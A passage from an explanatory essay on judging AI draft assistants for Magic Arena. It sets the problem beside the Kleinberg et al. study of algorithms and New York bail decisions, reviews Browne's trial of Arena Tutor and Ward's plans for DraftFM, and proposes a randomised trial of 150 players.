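Suppose the policy always takes B, and the model wrongly predicts 53% for it instead of 57%. The 30% of drafts with B have a weight of 3.33 and do four points better than predicted. The correction is 0.3 × 3.33 × 4 = 4 points, which raises the estimate to the correct 57%. If the model is right but the weights are wrong, the corrections average zero and the estimate is still right. If both are wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and in this example a weight of 2.5 instead of 3.33 would give 56%.

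For a whole draft, analysts apply such a correction at every pick, but the late corrections are still multiplied by all the earlier weights. Even a perfect model couldn't remove the luck of the games, which accounts for about 95% of the variation in observed win rates (1 − 0.23²), based on Rigaux and Kashima's ceiling. Neither method corrects for anything that affects both the pick and the result but is missing from the record, such as how well the player will play.

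### Bail decisions and missing results

Judges' bail decisions pose a similar problem, which *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) partly solves. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for the case at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this, using records from 2008 to 2013. Defendants in jail can't miss a court date, so the outcome is known only for the 73.6% whom the judges released.

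The algorithm's predictions often conflicted with the judges' decisions. For the riskiest 1% of defendants, it predicted a 62.6% chance of failing to appear, yet judges released almost half of them. Of those released, 56.3% did fail to appear. The judges might have known the risk and still been reluctant to jail anyone, so this doesn't prove that they misjudged it.

To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that the cases a judge hears depend mostly on who is working that day. They knew the results for defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, so they started with this group. They then had the algorithm jail the riskiest of these defendants until its release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. This procedure, called *contraction*, only jails more people, so it doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant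 would have done if released.

The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. The algorithm would have cut failures by 20.1% by jailing the same number in order of predicted risk. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth.

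Evaluating a policy that also releases people whom the judges jailed requires estimates of what those people would have done if released. The researchers assigned each jailed defendant the failure rate of similar defendants whom judges had released. On that basis, the algorithm could cut failures by 24.7% without jailing more people. In the published version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimate that it could instead jail 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures.

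Judges may know things that the record omits, so the jailed defendants could be riskier than they look. The researchers therefore tested the worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. More than half of the reduction in missed court appearances remained, as did a little under half of the reduction in jailing.

They also trained a clone of the judges, which predicted each judge's decision from the defendant's record. Releasing defendants in the order of the clone's predictions worked much better than the judges' own decisions. This supports the view that individual errors average out, and suggests that judges' departures from their usual pattern mostly reflected noise rather than useful knowledge. The comparison also includes defendants whose results nobody observed.

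A drafter takes one card and leaves the rest, so there is no equivalent of contraction. But the packs are random, much like the assignment of cases to judges. An analyst could compare everyone whose first pack contained card B, whether or not they took it, with everyone whose first pack didn't. Skill and taste don't affect who opens the card. If 30% take it and gain three points by doing so, the groups would differ by 0.9 points. Detecting that difference would take about 48,000 games per group, and a popular set may have that many for a common card. The comparison would measure B's value to the people who chose it, but not the value of a policy that changes all 45 picks.

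### Trials with real players

The bail results are simulations that assume judges would follow the algorithm, which they may not. Kleinberg and colleagues say that only experimental pilots could reveal the actual effects. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random.

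In *Auto-Drafting From Silver To Mythic For Under $5 On Magic Arena*, Browne describes a small one-player trial of Arena Tutor, Draftsim's draft assistant. Browne followed its advice while drafting *Theros Beyond Death* but could override it once per draft. Browne built the decks for the first nine drafts and won 48 of 64 games. In the tenth, the software also built the deck, which had only nine creatures and finished 1–3. Over all 15 drafts, Browne won 73.4% of games and reached Mythic, the highest rank.

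With 64 games, a win rate of 75% could reflect a true rate from about 64% to 86%, so the decks were probably better than average for the opponents they met. But Browne started at Silver, a low rank where many opponents are weak. The trial also followed four drafts with a total of two wins and twelve losses, and a player will probably do better after a run like that anyway. Browne didn't draft without the assistant at the same rank for comparison. Arena Tutor also relies on experts' ratings, so even a proper comparison would provide little evidence about cloning.

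DraftFM has had no published test of this kind. Ward promised a follow-up note that would use results from actual games to compare DraftFM's sealed ranking of cards in *The Hobbit* with six reviewers' grades, but the note doesn't appear to have come out by early December 2026. The rankings differ enough to make the test interesting, since rank correlations were 0.49 to 0.79 between reviewers and 0.40 to 0.64 between DraftFM and the reviewers.

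Even so, the planned comparison would test opinions about cards, not drafted decks. If it uses card win rates, their biases will affect the result. Ward also plans to treat each reviewer as a simple policy that takes the highest-graded card, and to measure how often that policy matches players' picks. This also measures pick agreement. Neither comparison involves anyone drafting with DraftFM.

### A trial that would settle it

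A randomised trial could show whether a policy drafts better than the players it copied. Researchers could recruit 150 users of 17Lands with a typical range of win rates and have each of them draft the same set ten times. Each player would pick without advice in five of the drafts, chosen at random, and would have to take the policy's card every time in the other five. The same player would build and play all ten decks, so differences in playing skill would cancel out. The policy's developers would have to finalise it before the trial began.

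Each table should have seven other human drafters, so that the policy gets the kind of packs it would get in real use. Each deck could then play six games against decks drawn at random from a common pool of human drafts. The games shouldn't use Arena's normal matchmaking, because it would give the more successful group stronger opponents and hide part of its advantage. Fixing the number of games also avoids the complications of stopping at seven wins or three losses.

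This would produce 750 drafts and 4,500 games in each group. The game count is slightly above the formula's 4,300 because games with the same deck aren't fully independent. If the policy's decks won 57% and the players' own decks 54%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about one to five points. If the two groups won equally often, the policy could still be up to two points better or worse. Ruling out a one-point advantage would take a trial roughly nine times as large.

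The researchers should count every draft in the group it was assigned to, even if the player ignored the policy or quit. Leaving those drafts out would probably remove some of the policy's worst drafts. They should also publish the analysis plan in advance and report the result either way, as Ward has promised to do.

The players would know when the software was choosing, and might play an unfamiliar deck badly or without much effort. To check this, the researchers could give copies of some decks to volunteers who don't know who drafted them. If the policy's decks did well only with the volunteers, the picks were good but didn't suit the players who had to use them. Another group could see the policy's advice and be free to ignore it, as they would with a real assistant.

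Builders could run the same trial on several policies, such as a plain clone, a clone set to imitate strong players, and a policy trained on results, using 750 drafts for each. If the policies with the highest pick agreement also won the most games, builders would have some reason to keep using agreement as an easier substitute for measuring wins.
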